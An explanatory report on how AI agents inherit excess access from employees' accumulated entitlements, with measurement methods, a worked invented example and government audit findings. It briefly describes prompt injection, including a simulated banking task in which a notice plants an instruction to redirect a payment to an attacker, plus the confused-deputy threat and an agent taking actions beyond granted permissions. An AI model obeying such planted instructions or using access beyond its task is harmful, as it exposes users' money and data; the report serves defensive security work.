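# How much excess authority AI agents inherit from people's job histories, and how to measure it

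## What does it mean for an AI agent to inherit a person's access?

Employees of a large organisation work through computer accounts, each with rights to do certain things, such as read a particular folder or approve payments in a particular system. These rights accumulate as people change jobs, join projects and cover for absent colleagues, and they often outlast the reason they were granted. In the simplest arrangement, an AI agent that works through such an account can do whatever the account allows, including things the employee stopped needing to do years ago. How much access the agent inherits depends on how the organisation gave the employee access and how the agent connects to the employee.

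### Entitlements, roles and least privilege

The basic unit of access is an *entitlement*, which is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource, such as approving payments in the finance system. Many papers and most software use the word "permission" instead. Granting entitlements is called *provisioning*, and removing them is called *deprovisioning*. Both are part of identity and access management (IAM), a branch of information security.

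*Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (Kern, 2026) points out that too much access leaves a security hole and too little disrupts the business. Excess access usually takes longer to discover, because someone who lacks an entitlement soon complains, while someone who has one too many usually has no reason to notice. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) made a similar point about protection software. People quickly detect a mistake that refuses access, but one that allows it "may go unnoticed in normal use".

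The same paper contains the classic statement of *least privilege*, which is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main argument was that this limits the damage from an accident or error to what the person or program could reach. It also argued that if fewer programs hold a privilege, investigators have fewer to check when someone suspects misuse. The principle covers programs as well as people, so it already applies to agents. But it measures privilege against "the job", which for an employee means a post held for years and for an agent may mean a ten-minute task. Measuring *excess authority*, the entitlements that someone holds but does not need, therefore requires specifying the job or task first.

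Large firms usually bundle entitlements into *roles* and give each role to everyone who does a certain job. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) set out the common model (NIST is the US government's standards institute). Administrators attach entitlements to roles and then assign people to roles, and one person can hold many roles. Leftover access was already part of the case for this design. *A Role-Based Access Control Model and Reference* (1999) argued that the risk of keeping "residual and inappropriate" rights grows with the number of separate links between people and entitlements that an organisation has to manage. With roles, administrators can handle a job change by assigning the new role and removing the old one.

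Only the first of those steps lets the person start work, though, and the basic model doesn't require the second. The 2001 proposal also requires that people be able to use several roles at once, so a role from an earlier job stays usable alongside the current one. As a safeguard, the proposal offers separation of duties, which lets an administrator declare two roles mutually exclusive so that, for example, nobody who requests spending can also approve it. This blocks only the dangerous combinations that someone has listed.

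Practitioners call the sequence of grants and removals the joiner–mover–leaver cycle. A joiner receives starting roles, a mover should swap old roles for new ones, and a leaver should lose all access. Software can automate much of this. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, describes a protocol that updates access rights when the personnel system shows that someone has joined, moved or left. An *exception* is access granted outside the normal role, usually for a project, an emergency or a blocked task. Exceptions fit the cycle badly because there is no particular reason for a personnel system to record that a project has ended.

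The backstop is a periodic *access review*, also called recertification, in which a department head or application administrator confirms or revokes people's entitlements. Regulation often drives these reviews. Kern describes them as costly and of limited effect, partly because reviewers lack the knowledge to judge the entitlements. Organisations usually have no structured record of who *should* hold which entitlements, so reviewers have nothing to compare the actual ones against.

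### One employee, eight years

Ruth, an invented employee, has spent eight years at one firm. She began in purchasing, where she added suppliers and raised purchase orders, then moved to accounts, where she approved payments. She now works in financial planning, where she reads the ledger, maintains the budget forecast and explains each month why the two differ. Two projects also required access beyond her role at the time. She received administrator rights on the old reporting database for a migration to a new finance system, and access to payroll files for work on an acquisition.

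Suppose nobody ever removed any of Ruth's access. Unless the firm declared the purchasing and accounts roles mutually exclusive, she can still create a supplier, order from it and approve the payment. Separation of duties exists to prevent this kind of combination. Her *leftover access* is everything she still holds from the two earlier jobs and the two lapsed exceptions. She does not use it and probably could not list it.

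Now Ruth asks an AI agent to prepare the monthly report. The agent needs to read the ledger and the forecast and save one document in one folder.

### What the agent is

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses "AI agent" to mean a system that combines a language model with tools, credentials and an objective, and chooses its actions to pursue that objective. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that queries a database or sends an email. A credential is a digital proof of identity or permission, such as a key or a token.

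*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, describes an AI agent as a loop. A program sends the language model a request and descriptions of the available tools. The model selects a tool, the program calls it, and the program can send the result back to the model as further context. This repeats until the task is finished or another stopping condition is met. The program holds the credentials. The draft forbids giving the model access to them, because hostile text in a document or web page could manipulate the model into disclosing them (known as prompt injection).

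The model chooses the actions, and the credentials determine which of them can succeed. Parkinson and colleagues therefore define an agent's effective authority as every combination of operation and resource that the agent can bring about, either directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. The definition deliberately counts what the agent could do, not just what it does. This distinction matters less for ordinary software. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a conventional automated account runs a stable program against predefined resources, whereas an agent interprets a goal and chooses among tools as it goes, so nobody can tell from an agent's code beforehand which permissions it will use.

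### Four ways an agent gets authority

Ruth can use a token to delegate access to an agent. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a procedure from the widely used OAuth 2.0 standard, in which she signs in to an authorisation server and approves the access the agent requests. The agent's program then receives a token that identifies both the agent and Ruth, without Ruth handing over her password. The token carries *scopes*, which are labels for broad kinds of access such as reading files. The agent can normally do anything that both the scopes and Ruth's own entitlements allow.

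However, scopes are coarse. Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope for reading files does not specify the purpose of the task or which documents are relevant. So a file-reading token from Ruth could give an agent access to the payroll files from the acquisition as well as the budget forecast. The agent inherits any of her leftover access that falls within the scopes.

Parkinson and colleagues describe a case on GitHub, a service that stores software projects in repositories. A user connects a coding assistant with an older, broad token and asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository. The task needs two read-only tools on that repository. With the broad token, the assistant has roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository open to the user. A newer, fine-grained token could have restricted the assistant to reading the one repository,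 but the user's next request, to fix a failing build, would then have needed a wider grant. Whoever issues the token largely decides how much access the agent inherits this way, and choosing a broad token saves trouble later.

**The user's own session or machine.** Some agents don't need a separate grant for each service. A browser agent clicks through web pages where the user is already signed in, and a desktop agent works on the user's files. In the finance system, such an agent's actions are hard to distinguish from Ruth's. South warns that agents that operate visual interfaces bypass the controls organisations put on programming interfaces. South uses the term impersonation for an agent acting indistinguishably from its user, and wants explicit delegation to replace it so that records show who did what.

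Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined how users could limit five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, gave users no way to set permissions for that browser, and it took actions there, such as opening Gmail, that required permission elsewhere in the product. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, asked for access to folders but gave users no way to withdraw that access once granted. An old session kept its grants when the user reopened it, although a new session started without them. The kept grants are a small example of leftover access, but they belong to the agent's session rather than to one of Ruth's past jobs.

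An agent working through Ruth's session inherits all her leftover access to every system the session reaches, unless the product or the operating system restricts it. If the agent is confined to one folder, it inherits only what she can do in that folder. An agent with full use of her browser also inherits her access to the purchasing system if she is signed in there.

**An existing role or service account.** An administrator can instead run the agent under a role that employees already hold, or under a *service account*, which is set up for a program. The agent then doesn't inherit the access Ruth has because of her personal history. An agent with only the financial planning role gets neither her purchasing entitlements nor her two exceptions.

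An agent with its own role or account still inherits the history of that role or account. If the firm defined the planning role from the access planners already held, the role may include access that several of them no longer needed. A service account may likewise keep entitlements for a retired program. Sharing the agent creates another problem. Suppose its account can read payroll files, and a colleague who isn't allowed to see them asks it for a summary. An intermediary that uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it is a *confused deputy*, which Surapani and colleagues count among the main threats to tool-using agents. In this case, the person gains access through the agent rather than the agent inheriting it from the person.

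**Separate identity.** The firm can also register the agent as a separate identity and give it its own entitlements. The agent then uses short-lived credentials to authenticate as itself and obtain tokens on its own behalf, following the procedure in Kasselman and colleagues' draft. According to South, identity vendors including Microsoft and Okta have begun to offer products for this. A proposed extension to the provisioning protocol would record each agent's owners and group memberships, much as the protocol records information about employees.

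An agent with its own identity doesn't inherit Ruth's leftover access by default, but it would if an administrator set it up by copying her account. A separate identity alone therefore shows little about what the agent can access. The agent can also gain more access over time. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments, with no change to its code. They recommend fresh approval whenever someone adds a tool.

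A dedicated identity starts without leftover access, and Parkinson and colleagues note that industry guidance recommends one for each agent, with a specific scope. They say firms struggle to follow this guidance because general-purpose agents do many different tasks, so a fixed set of entitlements large enough for all of them will often exceed what any one task needs. Employees can also connect an assistant without telling the IT department. Surapani and colleagues report that such unregistered agents run on access that people have delegated, on shared keys or on credentials stored on a local machine. An owner's leftover access can easily carry over to the agent in these arrangements. South expects some agents to alternate between acting for a user and acting independently, so whether they inherit a person's access would differ from one action to the next.

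### Two amounts to measure

Ruth's excess authority is whatever access she has beyond what her current job requires. The agent's excess is measured against its task instead, so the two amounts can differ widely.

If the agent works with all of Ruth's access, it inherits her leftover permissions for the supplier records, the payment approvals, the old database and the payroll files. It also inherits entitlements that Ruth needs for her job but the agent doesn't need for the report. For example, Ruth must be able to change the budget forecast, so the agent could change it too, even though it only has to read it. This second kind of excess is the *job-to-task gap*, and it would exist even if Ruth had joined the firm last week with a perfectly chosen role.

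The remedies also differ. Cleaning up Ruth's account stops the agent from reaching the payroll files, but the agent can still alter the forecast. Giving the agent its own narrow identity solves both problems for the agent, but Ruth's account keeps its leftover access, which the next tool she connects could inherit. Most of the available evidence concerns people, so it bears on the first question. Applying it to an agent is an inference that holds only to the extent that the way the agent gets its authority passes on its owner's leftover access.

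## How can excess authority be measured?

Measuring excess authority requires a list of the entitlements someone holds and a list of the entitlements they need. Most organisations can get the first list from their own systems, but the second is much harder to obtain.

### Comparing what people hold with what they need

Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, use a confusion matrix, a four-cell table for scoring yes-or-no predictions. Each person-entitlement pair goes into one cell, depending on whether the person holds the entitlement and whether they should hold it under the organisation's security policy.

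| | Held | Not held |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed** | Correct grant (true positive, TP) | Missing access (false negative, FN) |
| **Not needed** | Excess (false positive, FP) | Correctly withheld (true negative, TN) |

Three rates follow from the table:

- The *false discovery rate* is the excess divided by everything held: FP / (TP + FP).
- The *false omission rate* is the missing access divided by everything not held: FN / (FN + TN).
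- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity, TP / (TP + FN), and specificity, TN / (TN + FP). Sensitivity is the share of needed entitlements that people hold, and specificity is the share of unneeded ones that they don't.

Baumer and colleagues built a small data set for an experiment with reviewers. The people in it hold 160 entitlements but need only 80 of them, and the other 232 possible entitlements are correctly withheld. The false discovery rate is 80/160, or 50%. Sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 232/312, or 74.4%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 87.2%.

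They define the goal of an access review as lowering the false discovery rate without lowering balanced accuracy. Without the second condition, a reviewer could meet the goal by revoking everything except one needed entitlement. The false discovery rate would fall to zero, but hardly anyone could work, and balanced accuracy would fall to about 51%.

In a large organisation, however, excess barely affects balanced accuracy. One company that Kern studied had 420,387 permissions. Suppose an employee there holds 200 of them and needs 154. Specificity is already 99.99%, because the employee lacks nearly all the permissions they don't need. Removing all 46 excess entitlements would raise balanced accuracy by about 0.005 percentage points, while wrongly removing one needed entitlement would lower it by about 0.3. A review that removed all the excess and one needed entitlement would therefore lower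 balanced accuracy and fail the test. For a large system, reporting the false discovery rate and the number of missing entitlements separately is more informative.

All these rates also depend on what the auditor treats as the policy. If the auditor uses the firm's role definitions, every permission in a role counts as needed, so an overly broad role shows no excess. An auditor who instead compares permissions with what the job requires will find more excess.

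### Splitting the agent's excess

Let G be the set of entitlements a person holds, J the set their current job needs, and T the set the agent's task needs. The person's excess is G ∖ J, the entitlements they hold but don't need for their current job. If the agent has all of the person's entitlements, its excess is G ∖ T.

Assume for now that the task is part of the job, so that T lies inside J. Any entitlement in G ∖ T is then either outside J, in which case neither the job nor the task needs it, or inside J, in which case the job needs it but the task doesn't. This gives:

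G ∖ T = (G ∖ J) ∪ ((G ∩ J) ∖ T)

The agent's total excess is the person's own excess, which the agent inherits in full, plus the job-to-task gap. The two parts don't overlap, so their sizes can be added.

The assumption fails when someone takes on work outside their normal job, such as covering for a colleague. The formula would then count access the agent needs as excess. The simplest correction is to include the temporary duty in J while it lasts.

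Many agents hold less than G because a token's scopes or the product's settings restrict them. For these agents, the same formula works with their actual access, A, in place of G. An agent with its own identity may hold entitlements its owner never had, so A can include excess that the agent didn't inherit.

The person's excess, G ∖ J, can come from earlier jobs, lapsed exceptions or over-broad roles. Leftover access consists of the first two. Excess from an over-broad role does not depend on the person's history, since a new colleague given the same role would receive it on the first day.

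Some entitlements have more than one origin. For example, Ruth's old accounts role and her current planning role might both let her export the supplier list, although planners never need to. It makes sense to count this entitlement under the planning role, which is over-broad, because she would keep it even if the firm removed her old role. Counting it under both would make the sum across origins larger than her total excess authority.

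### A worked example

In an invented example, Ruth holds 200 entitlements. Her planning job needs 154 of them, and the monthly report needs 6, because reading the ledger and the forecast involves several tables. She has every entitlement that her job and the report require.

Ruth has 200 entitlements and her job needs 154, so her own excess is 46. Of these, 25 come from her earlier jobs, 12 from lapsed exceptions and 9 from over-broad roles. The task needs only 6 of the 154, so the job-to-task gap is 148. An agent with all of Ruth's access therefore has 46 + 148 = 194 excess entitlements.

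| Situation | Held by the agent | Ruth's excess | Agent's excess | Agent's false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 200 | 46 | 194 | 97.0% |
| The firm removes Ruth's leftover access | 163 | 9 | 157 | 96.3% |
| A perfect review removes everything her job doesn't need | 154 | 0 | 148 | 96.1% |
| The agent gets its own identity with only the 6 entitlements | 6 | 46 | 0 | 0% |

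Ruth's false discovery rate is 23%. Baumer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, whose estimates for medium and large organisations averaged 22.8%. Her leftover access accounts for 37 of the agent's 194 excess entitlements, or 19%. Even a perfect review of whether she needs her access for her job would leave the agent with 148 entitlements it doesn't need.

That review removes almost a quarter of the agent's excess entitlements but hardly changes its false discovery rate, because the task needs so few entitlements that nearly all the agent holds are excess both before and after the review. For narrow tasks, the number of excess entitlements is therefore a better measure of progress than the false discovery rate.

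The 19% also depends heavily on the size of the task. If the agent took over much of Ruth's work and needed 100 entitlements, its excess would fall to 100, and the same 37 leftover entitlements would be 37% of it. So leftover access is a larger share of the excess for agents with broad duties than for agents with narrow ones, even when their owners have identical accounts.

### What counts as one entitlement

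Counts of excess entitlements depend on how finely a system divides up access. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examines small cloud programs on Amazon Web Services, where a developer can use a wildcard to grant many permissions at once. A single wildcard for Amazon's S3 storage service covers 106 actions. An auditor could record this as 1 excess entitlement or as more than 100, so comparisons between systems mean little unless they use the same unit.

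Measured excess also depends on whether permissions are compared with the needs of a whole group or of each member. In one application in the study, five functions shared a policy with six permissions, and each function needed only one. The policy looks reasonable for the group, which needed up to five of the six permissions. But when each function is counted separately, the five held 30 permissions in total and needed 5, so 83% of their access was excess. A job role that covers many tasks can look reasonable for the same reason.

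Measuring authority in coarse units can also hide excess completely. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated banking task in which an agent reads a landlord's notice and raises the rent payment, standing order 7. The notice also contains an attacker's instruction to redirect standing order 6 to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool for updating payments. An auditor who counts tools would find no excess, because the task needs that tool, but one who counts operations on particular resources would see that the agent can also change order 6, which the task doesn't require.

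Finer units create a different problem, because the number of possible actions can become practically unlimited. Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, scored policies that grant access through rules about the user, the resource and the circumstances of a request. One version of their data allowed 510 million combinations. Almost any useful rule permits far more combinations than anyone uses, so the false discovery rate is close to 100% even for a good policy. They instead used the false positive rate, which is the share of all unneeded combinations that the policy allows. That rate can be used to compare policies, but it can look low even when the excess is large, since a rate of 1% would still allow about 5 million unneeded combinations in that version of the data.

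Sharma and colleagues deal with the same difficulty by sampling. Their tool, Ajar, tests software that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run. At each step of a task, Ajar gives this software calls that the task needs and calls that it doesn't, including ones the agent never proposed. The result shows how much unneeded access the software would have allowed in the sample.

### Why need is hard to observe

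An ordinary program's code shows which permissions it needs. Yeboah-Duako and Datta built a tool that finds every call a program makes to a cloud service, looks up the permissions each call requires and compares them with those the developer granted. This method doesn't work for people, and it works poorly for agents that choose their tools as they go.

For agents, researchers have instead listed the permissions that individual tasks need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) used 600 written requests from a fictional company, each labelled with the permissions it requires. Independent experts relabelled requests and agreed almost perfectly with the original labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.967, where 1 is perfect agreement). But they had only 15 permissions to choose from. Agreement would probably be lower at a real firm with thousands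 of entitlements and requests that omit details.

A task may also have more than one solution. Ruth's agent could read the ledger directly or use an exported copy, and the two routes need different entitlements. Sharma and colleagues take the required calls from a model solution to each task, but they put reasonable but unnecessary calls in a separate category. Without that category, an auditor who knows only one route would count the entitlements for the other as excess.

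Nobody has comparable labels for most people's jobs, so the usual substitute is a record of what people have used. For example, *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, a paper on AWS, describes a method that starts from an application's existing policy and access history. The method then searches for the tightest modification of the policy that would still have allowed everything in the history. Permissions the application didn't use count as excess unless the modified policy still covers them.

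### Scoring a policy against later use

A policy based on past use can still block something that people need next month. This error is called under-privilege, where people lack access they need. The opposite error, over-privilege, is access that people have but don't need. *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (Sanders and Yue, 2018) defines the task of balancing the two as the Privilege Error Minimization Problem, and compares three ways of generating policies using 5.2 million log entries from AWS.

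Their 2019 paper explains how such a test works. An algorithm generates a policy from activity in one period (the observation period), and the researchers score it against activity in the next (the operation period). Access that the policy grants but nobody uses in the operation period counts as over-privilege, while access that someone tries to use but the policy denies counts as under-privilege. The periods are kept in order because people change jobs. If the researchers mixed events from both periods at random, the algorithm could learn from activity in someone's new job before the move had happened.

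Sanders and Yue (2020), in *Assigning Privileges In An Access Control System*, a patent application, combine the two errors in a single score called the F measure. It uses *precision*, the share of granted entitlements that people used, and *recall*, the share of entitlements people used that the policy had granted. If use is a perfect guide to need, precision is 1 minus the false discovery rate. The standard formula is:

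F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A higher β gives more weight to recall, and so to avoiding under-privilege. Suppose Ruth's firm is choosing between two grants for her agent. The narrow grant has 5 of the 6 entitlements the agent needs and nothing else. The wider grant has all 6, plus 6 it doesn't need. With β = 1, the narrow grant scores 0.91 and the wider one 0.67. With β = 3, the narrow grant scores 0.85 and the wider one 0.91.

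The narrow grant does better in the first comparison even though the agent can't finish the report with it. A single score can hide this kind of failure, so it is safer to report the two errors separately, as Sharma and colleagues do. Two of the products they tested allowed almost the same amount of unneeded access but differed by 37 percentage points in the share of ordinary tasks completed.

### Where use misleads

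Measuring excess by use can overstate it when a duty is rare. If Ruth submits the budget once a year, most 30-day logs won't include the submission, and her entitlement to do it will look unnecessary. Sanders and Yue's recall score can also hide this mistake because it counts every logged event, which gives frequent actions more weight than rare ones. In the first month of their 2019 data, the average active user performed about 9,100 actions, so blocking one, even the budget submission, would lower that user's recall by about 0.01 percentage points.

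The same data show how many actions a short observation period can miss. The company gave its users access to everything, so earlier decisions about permissions didn't limit what appeared in the logs. The 17 people active in the first month used an average of 66 different actions each, and the 26 active in the last month used 63. Over the full 16 months, all 38 users averaged 168.

Those groups contain different people, some of whom may have changed duties, so they may not still have needed all 168 actions. This is a particular problem for measuring leftover access, because a longer window captures more rare duties but also more work from previous jobs. If Ruth's firm looked back far enough, the log would show her approving payments in accounts, and her leftover access would look necessary. Starting the window at her last job change would avoid this, but would leave very little data for someone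 who changed jobs recently.

Measuring excess authority by use can also understate it. Kern points out that access logs can't reveal an unneeded entitlement if the person uses it. Ruth might still look up supplier records out of habit, and the log would then suggest that her planning job requires them. The same can happen with an agent. In the rent task, Sharma and colleagues classify checking the account balance as harmless but unnecessary. An agent that checked it every time would create a record that seemed to justify the access.

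Excess authority is overestimated when duties are rare or observation windows are short, and underestimated when people habitually use access they don't need. These errors won't necessarily cancel out. For example, someone with many seasonal duties and few old habits would appear to have far more excess authority than they do.

Logs have practical limits too. Kern notes that operating systems and databases often record access in detail, while business applications tend to record less. Privacy law can also restrict the use of access logs, because they let an employer monitor individual staff. A denied request may suggest that a person is missing access, but it doesn't prove that they should have it.

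### What records of changes can add

Kern proposes using *transaction logs*, which record changes to people's details and access. For example, a transaction log would show when Ruth received the right to approve payments and when her department changed, while an access log might show that she approved a payment on Tuesday.

Kern identifies three kinds of useful evidence in these logs. When someone joins, their first entitlements are likely to be fairly accurate, because nothing has had time to accumulate. Access that people regularly gain or lose when they change departments probably depends on the department. When a reviewer revokes an entitlement, that is good evidence that it was excess, because reviewers tend to approve access when in doubt.

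In a case study, Kern and co-researchers applied the second idea at a large pharmaceutical technology company with records for 35,559 people and other identities. An algorithm searched for rules linking changes in people's details to changes in their roles. The researchers took 20 rules that held in at least 95% of relevant cases and found 1,157 role assignments that contradicted them. The company's experts checked a selection and confirmed that it included likely cases of excess access, but they didn't have time to check the rest. The study therefore can't show how many of the 1,157 were excess, or how much excess the rules missed.

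Rules learned from past changes can also miss excess authority when it is common. If almost everyone who leaves purchasing keeps the purchasing role, keeping it will look normal. Kern adds that logs usually contain more grants than removals, and that grants are more likely than removals to be mistaken.

Still, unlike access logs, transaction logs contain the information needed to split G ∖ J by origin. Once an auditor has decided that Ruth doesn't need an entitlement, the date and source of the grant can show whether it came from her time in purchasing, from the acquisition project or with her current role. A list of her present access or a log of what she has used often can't show this.

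### Weighting by severity

Counting entitlements gives the right to approve a payment the same weight as the right to read an old price list. Sharma and colleagues therefore weight each unneeded call by whether its effects are reversible and how far they reach. A reversible action has a weight of 1 if it affects only the user's own resources, such as reading a file, and 3 if it affects someone else. An irreversible action has a weight of 9 if it is limited to the user's own resources and 27 if it involves money or another person. The main score is the total weight of the unneeded calls that the software allows, divided by the total weight of all unneeded calls in the test.

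Noyan uses a gentler scale, which gives permissions weights of 3, 2 or 1 depending on their risk. Noyan trained a model to predict which permissions each request needed, then examined the unneeded ones the model granted. The three most common were permissions to read databases, email and the company's internal wiki. Even these weights moved permission to send email outside the company up to second place.

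The choice of weights can also determine which fix looks better. Suppose Ruth's firm can remove either her 37 leftover entitlements or 60 rights to read files that her job needs but the agent's task doesn't. Of the leftover entitlements, 5 allow irreversible actions involving money or suppliers, 4 allow irreversible changes to the old database, and 28 only allow reading. The table shows how much excess each option removes from the agent.

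| Option | Number removed | Weight removed (27, 9 and 1) | Weight removed (3, 2 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove leftover access | 37 | 199 | 51 |
| Remove 60 reading rights | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Removing the reading rights is better by plain count and with the gentler weights, but with the weights from *Ajar*, removing the leftover access is more than three times as good. None of these weights comes from data on actual losses, so an organisation that uses them should also report the plain counts and check whether its conclusion holds under another reasonable set of weights.

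The two sources also disagree about what is severe. Noyan puts reading a database in the highest risk category, while Sharma and colleagues give the lowest weight to reading that affects only the user's own resources. In the case of Ruth's payroll access, a scale based on reversibility could treat reading a salary file as minor because it changes nothing in the system. But if the agent then puts the salaries in a report, nobody can undo the disclosure.

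Simple counts also leave out how long the agent holds each entitlement. Sanders and Yue argue that the risk from an unneeded privilege grows the longer someone holds it. A measure can include this by multiplying the number of excess entitlements by the hours the agent holds them. With 194 excess entitlements, a ten-minute token gives the agent about 32 entitlement-hours of excess, while a 30-day token gives it almost 140,000. This measure shows the benefit of short-lived credentials, but it could make a brief grant look safer than it is, since an agent may need only a few seconds to approve a payment.

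## How do job changes and exceptions leave people with too much access?

When Ruth moved from purchasing to accounts, she couldn't approve payments until someone gave her the right, so she or her new manager would have asked for it within days. Nobody had a similar reason to ask the firm to remove her right to create suppliers. That right didn't get in the way of her new work, her old manager no longer had to think about her, and her new manager may not have known about it. Leftover access can build up this way for years even when everyone acts reasonably.

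### What happens during a job change

A job change starts with a request for new access, and the person making it often doesn't know what to ask for. For *Information Risk in Financial Institutions* (2007), Sinclair, Smith and colleagues visited retail and investment banks several times, and members of the team spent three weeks inside one investment bank's security group. The large investment banks had thousands of systems and millions of entitlements. New or transferred employees commonly requested a copy of whatever access "the most well-endowed person in the department" had.

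Copying one person's access gives their leftover entitlements to people who never did the earlier jobs. Suppose the five members of a department have 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 excess entitlements, an average of 15. A newcomer whose access is copied from the fifth member starts with 40. After five such hires the average is 27.5, and removing the excess from the original account would not change the five copies. Copying also makes a new joiner's first entitlements less useful as a clue. Kern expects these to be fairly accurate, but they can't be where the firm has copied them from a colleague with a long history.

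People may also keep old access while they hand over their previous job. Kern, Baumer and colleagues (2023), in *Maintain High-Quality Access Control Policies*, interviewed people responsible for access at five companies and two consultants who had worked for about 60 more. One interviewee said that people who change departments often continue with tasks for the old department during a transition period, so the company waits until afterwards to remove access it already knows is outdated. Sinclair and colleagues give the example of an accounts clerk who keeps the right to write cheques after a promotion, to help out at busy times. If the clerk's new job includes the right to edit or delete the records of those cheques, the clerk can steal money and hide the theft.

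During a handover, people still need their old access for work from their previous job. That access becomes excess only when the last of the old tasks ends, and organizations usually don't record that date. The personnel system shows when the transfer happened, but that may be months before the old access is safe to remove.

Someone also has to be responsible for removing access. Many of the banks' employees reported to several managers at once, each in charge of a different project or activity, and Sinclair and colleagues found that this made it unclear who should approve or end access. Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* (2014), the Norwegian auditor general's audit of access to patient records, describes a similar gap in four hospital trusts. The trusts had made heads of clinics and departments responsible for granting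 and managing access. The departments told the auditors that maintaining access was a task for the level above, but that level neither checked people's access systematically nor followed up on whether the departments were doing it.

Even a willing manager may not know what to remove. Kern and colleagues report that central access teams see the overall structure but struggle to judge which entitlements a particular employee needs. Department heads know the work, but the entitlements they review may have numbers for names and no description. When in doubt, the companies often tolerated excess access rather than risk stopping someone from working.

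Removing the old role may not be enough either. All five companies used roles alongside entitlements that administrators granted to people directly. If Ruth's firm takes away her purchasing role, but someone had also given her a direct right to create suppliers, perhaps to fix a problem quickly, she keeps that right. Kern and colleagues examined the records of a large financial company with 7,344 users and found that about 31% of its 3.7 million grants were redundant, meaning the person already had the same access by another route. Redundant grants add no authority while both routes exist, but an administrator can easily remove one and wrongly believe the access is gone.

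Reorganisations make these problems worse because they change many jobs at once. The interviewees' most common reason for unscheduled repairs to access rules was that departments had merged or the company had acquired another. But they were reluctant to change roles that didn't correspond to a clear group of people, because it took a lot of work and they feared making mistakes. At the financial company, 524 of 2,385 business roles had no members and 146 contained no entitlements. Some had neither, so 590 roles, about a quarter, were empty in one way or the other. A role without members gives nobody excess access, but the empty roles show how rarely anyone had cleaned up after earlier changes.

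A reorganisation can also leave people with too much access even if they stay in the same job. Sinclair and colleagues imagine a bank unit that splits its client accounts into two sets and forbids staff who handle one set from seeing the other. The old access group covers the whole unit, so everyone can still see both sets until someone divides the group. An organisation's structure can have the same effect without a recent change. Riksrevisjonen found that midwives at the University Hospital of North Norway could open records across several hospital sites because all the sites belonged to one department.

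These events are frequent in large firms. Over a few months at the investment bank, one group of 3,000 people went through 1,000 changes to its structure, and 158 people in another group changed jobs within weeks. Staff reviewing access at the time had to work from a frozen copy of the records because they couldn't have kept up with the changes.

### What audits have found about movers and leavers

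The Norwegian auditors tested four departments in each of the four trusts in April and May 2014. They interviewed staff, watched them use the record system and made spot checks in patient records. None of the trusts had a routine for ending access when an employee moved to another workplace within the trust, and none produced reports of who currently had access. All four had staff with access they no longer needed.

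The trusts did better with people who left altogether, because access to the record system stopped when their pay stopped. An employer has its own reasons to stop paying someone who leaves, but no such reason to record when a nurse who moved to another ward last month has finished helping on the old one.

Results varied among places without a routine, though. Spot checks in Oslo and Trondheim found unused access that nobody had closed, while staff in Bergen had mostly closed it. Some of the difference probably comes from local habits, which a survey of written procedures would miss.

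*FEMA Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems* (2023), an audit by the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that the disaster relief agency FEMA did not promptly remove or adjust access when staff left or changed positions. According to the trade news site HSToday, 2,797 people transferred between FEMA offices from October 2020 to January 2022, and the agency couldn't demonstrate that it had removed the access they no longer needed.

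Fewer than 2,797 people may have kept access they didn't need, because some may have lost their old access without FEMA keeping proof of it, and others may have needed the same systems in both offices. The audit found that FEMA had no process for making sure people lost access they no longer needed. This is evidence of how job changes can lead to excess access, but not of how much excess there was.

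The immigration agency USCIS had the same weakness. DHS OIG's *USCIS Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems* (2022) found that the agency had no adequate process for verifying access after transfers. According to HSToday, USCIS was also supposed to disable people's access immediately when they left, but it had failed to do so for 98 of the 297 leavers (33%) in the auditors' statistical sample.

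A third audit, DHS OIG's *ICE Should Improve Controls Restrict Unauthorized Access Its Systems and Information*, found that the immigration enforcement agency didn't consistently remove access when people left or changed positions, even though it had a layered process for managing that access.

Removing access should be easier when people leave than when they change jobs, because all of it has to go, but the department had trouble even with leavers' identity cards. FEDagent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors* reports on an audit of 137,375 cardholders who left between the 2018 and 2021 financial years. The department revoked 51% of the cards within the required 18 hours and 22% late, and may never have revoked the other 27%, about 37,000 cards. It disputed the exact numbers but accepted that thousands of cards had stayed valid when they shouldn't have. The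 auditors blamed the lack of a reliable way to make managers report departures promptly.

An organisation that often fails to remove leavers' access probably does worse with movers. The Norwegian audit supports this, and the American ones are consistent with it, but none of them measured both groups in the same way.

An audit of the border agency CBP found excess access that job changes don't explain. FedScoop reports that CBP, too, failed to review and remove access after people left or transferred. But the audit also found that all of the agency's more than 76,000 network users could use a highly privileged service account to change passwords and permissions. Even a perfect process for updating access when people change jobs would not have fixed this.

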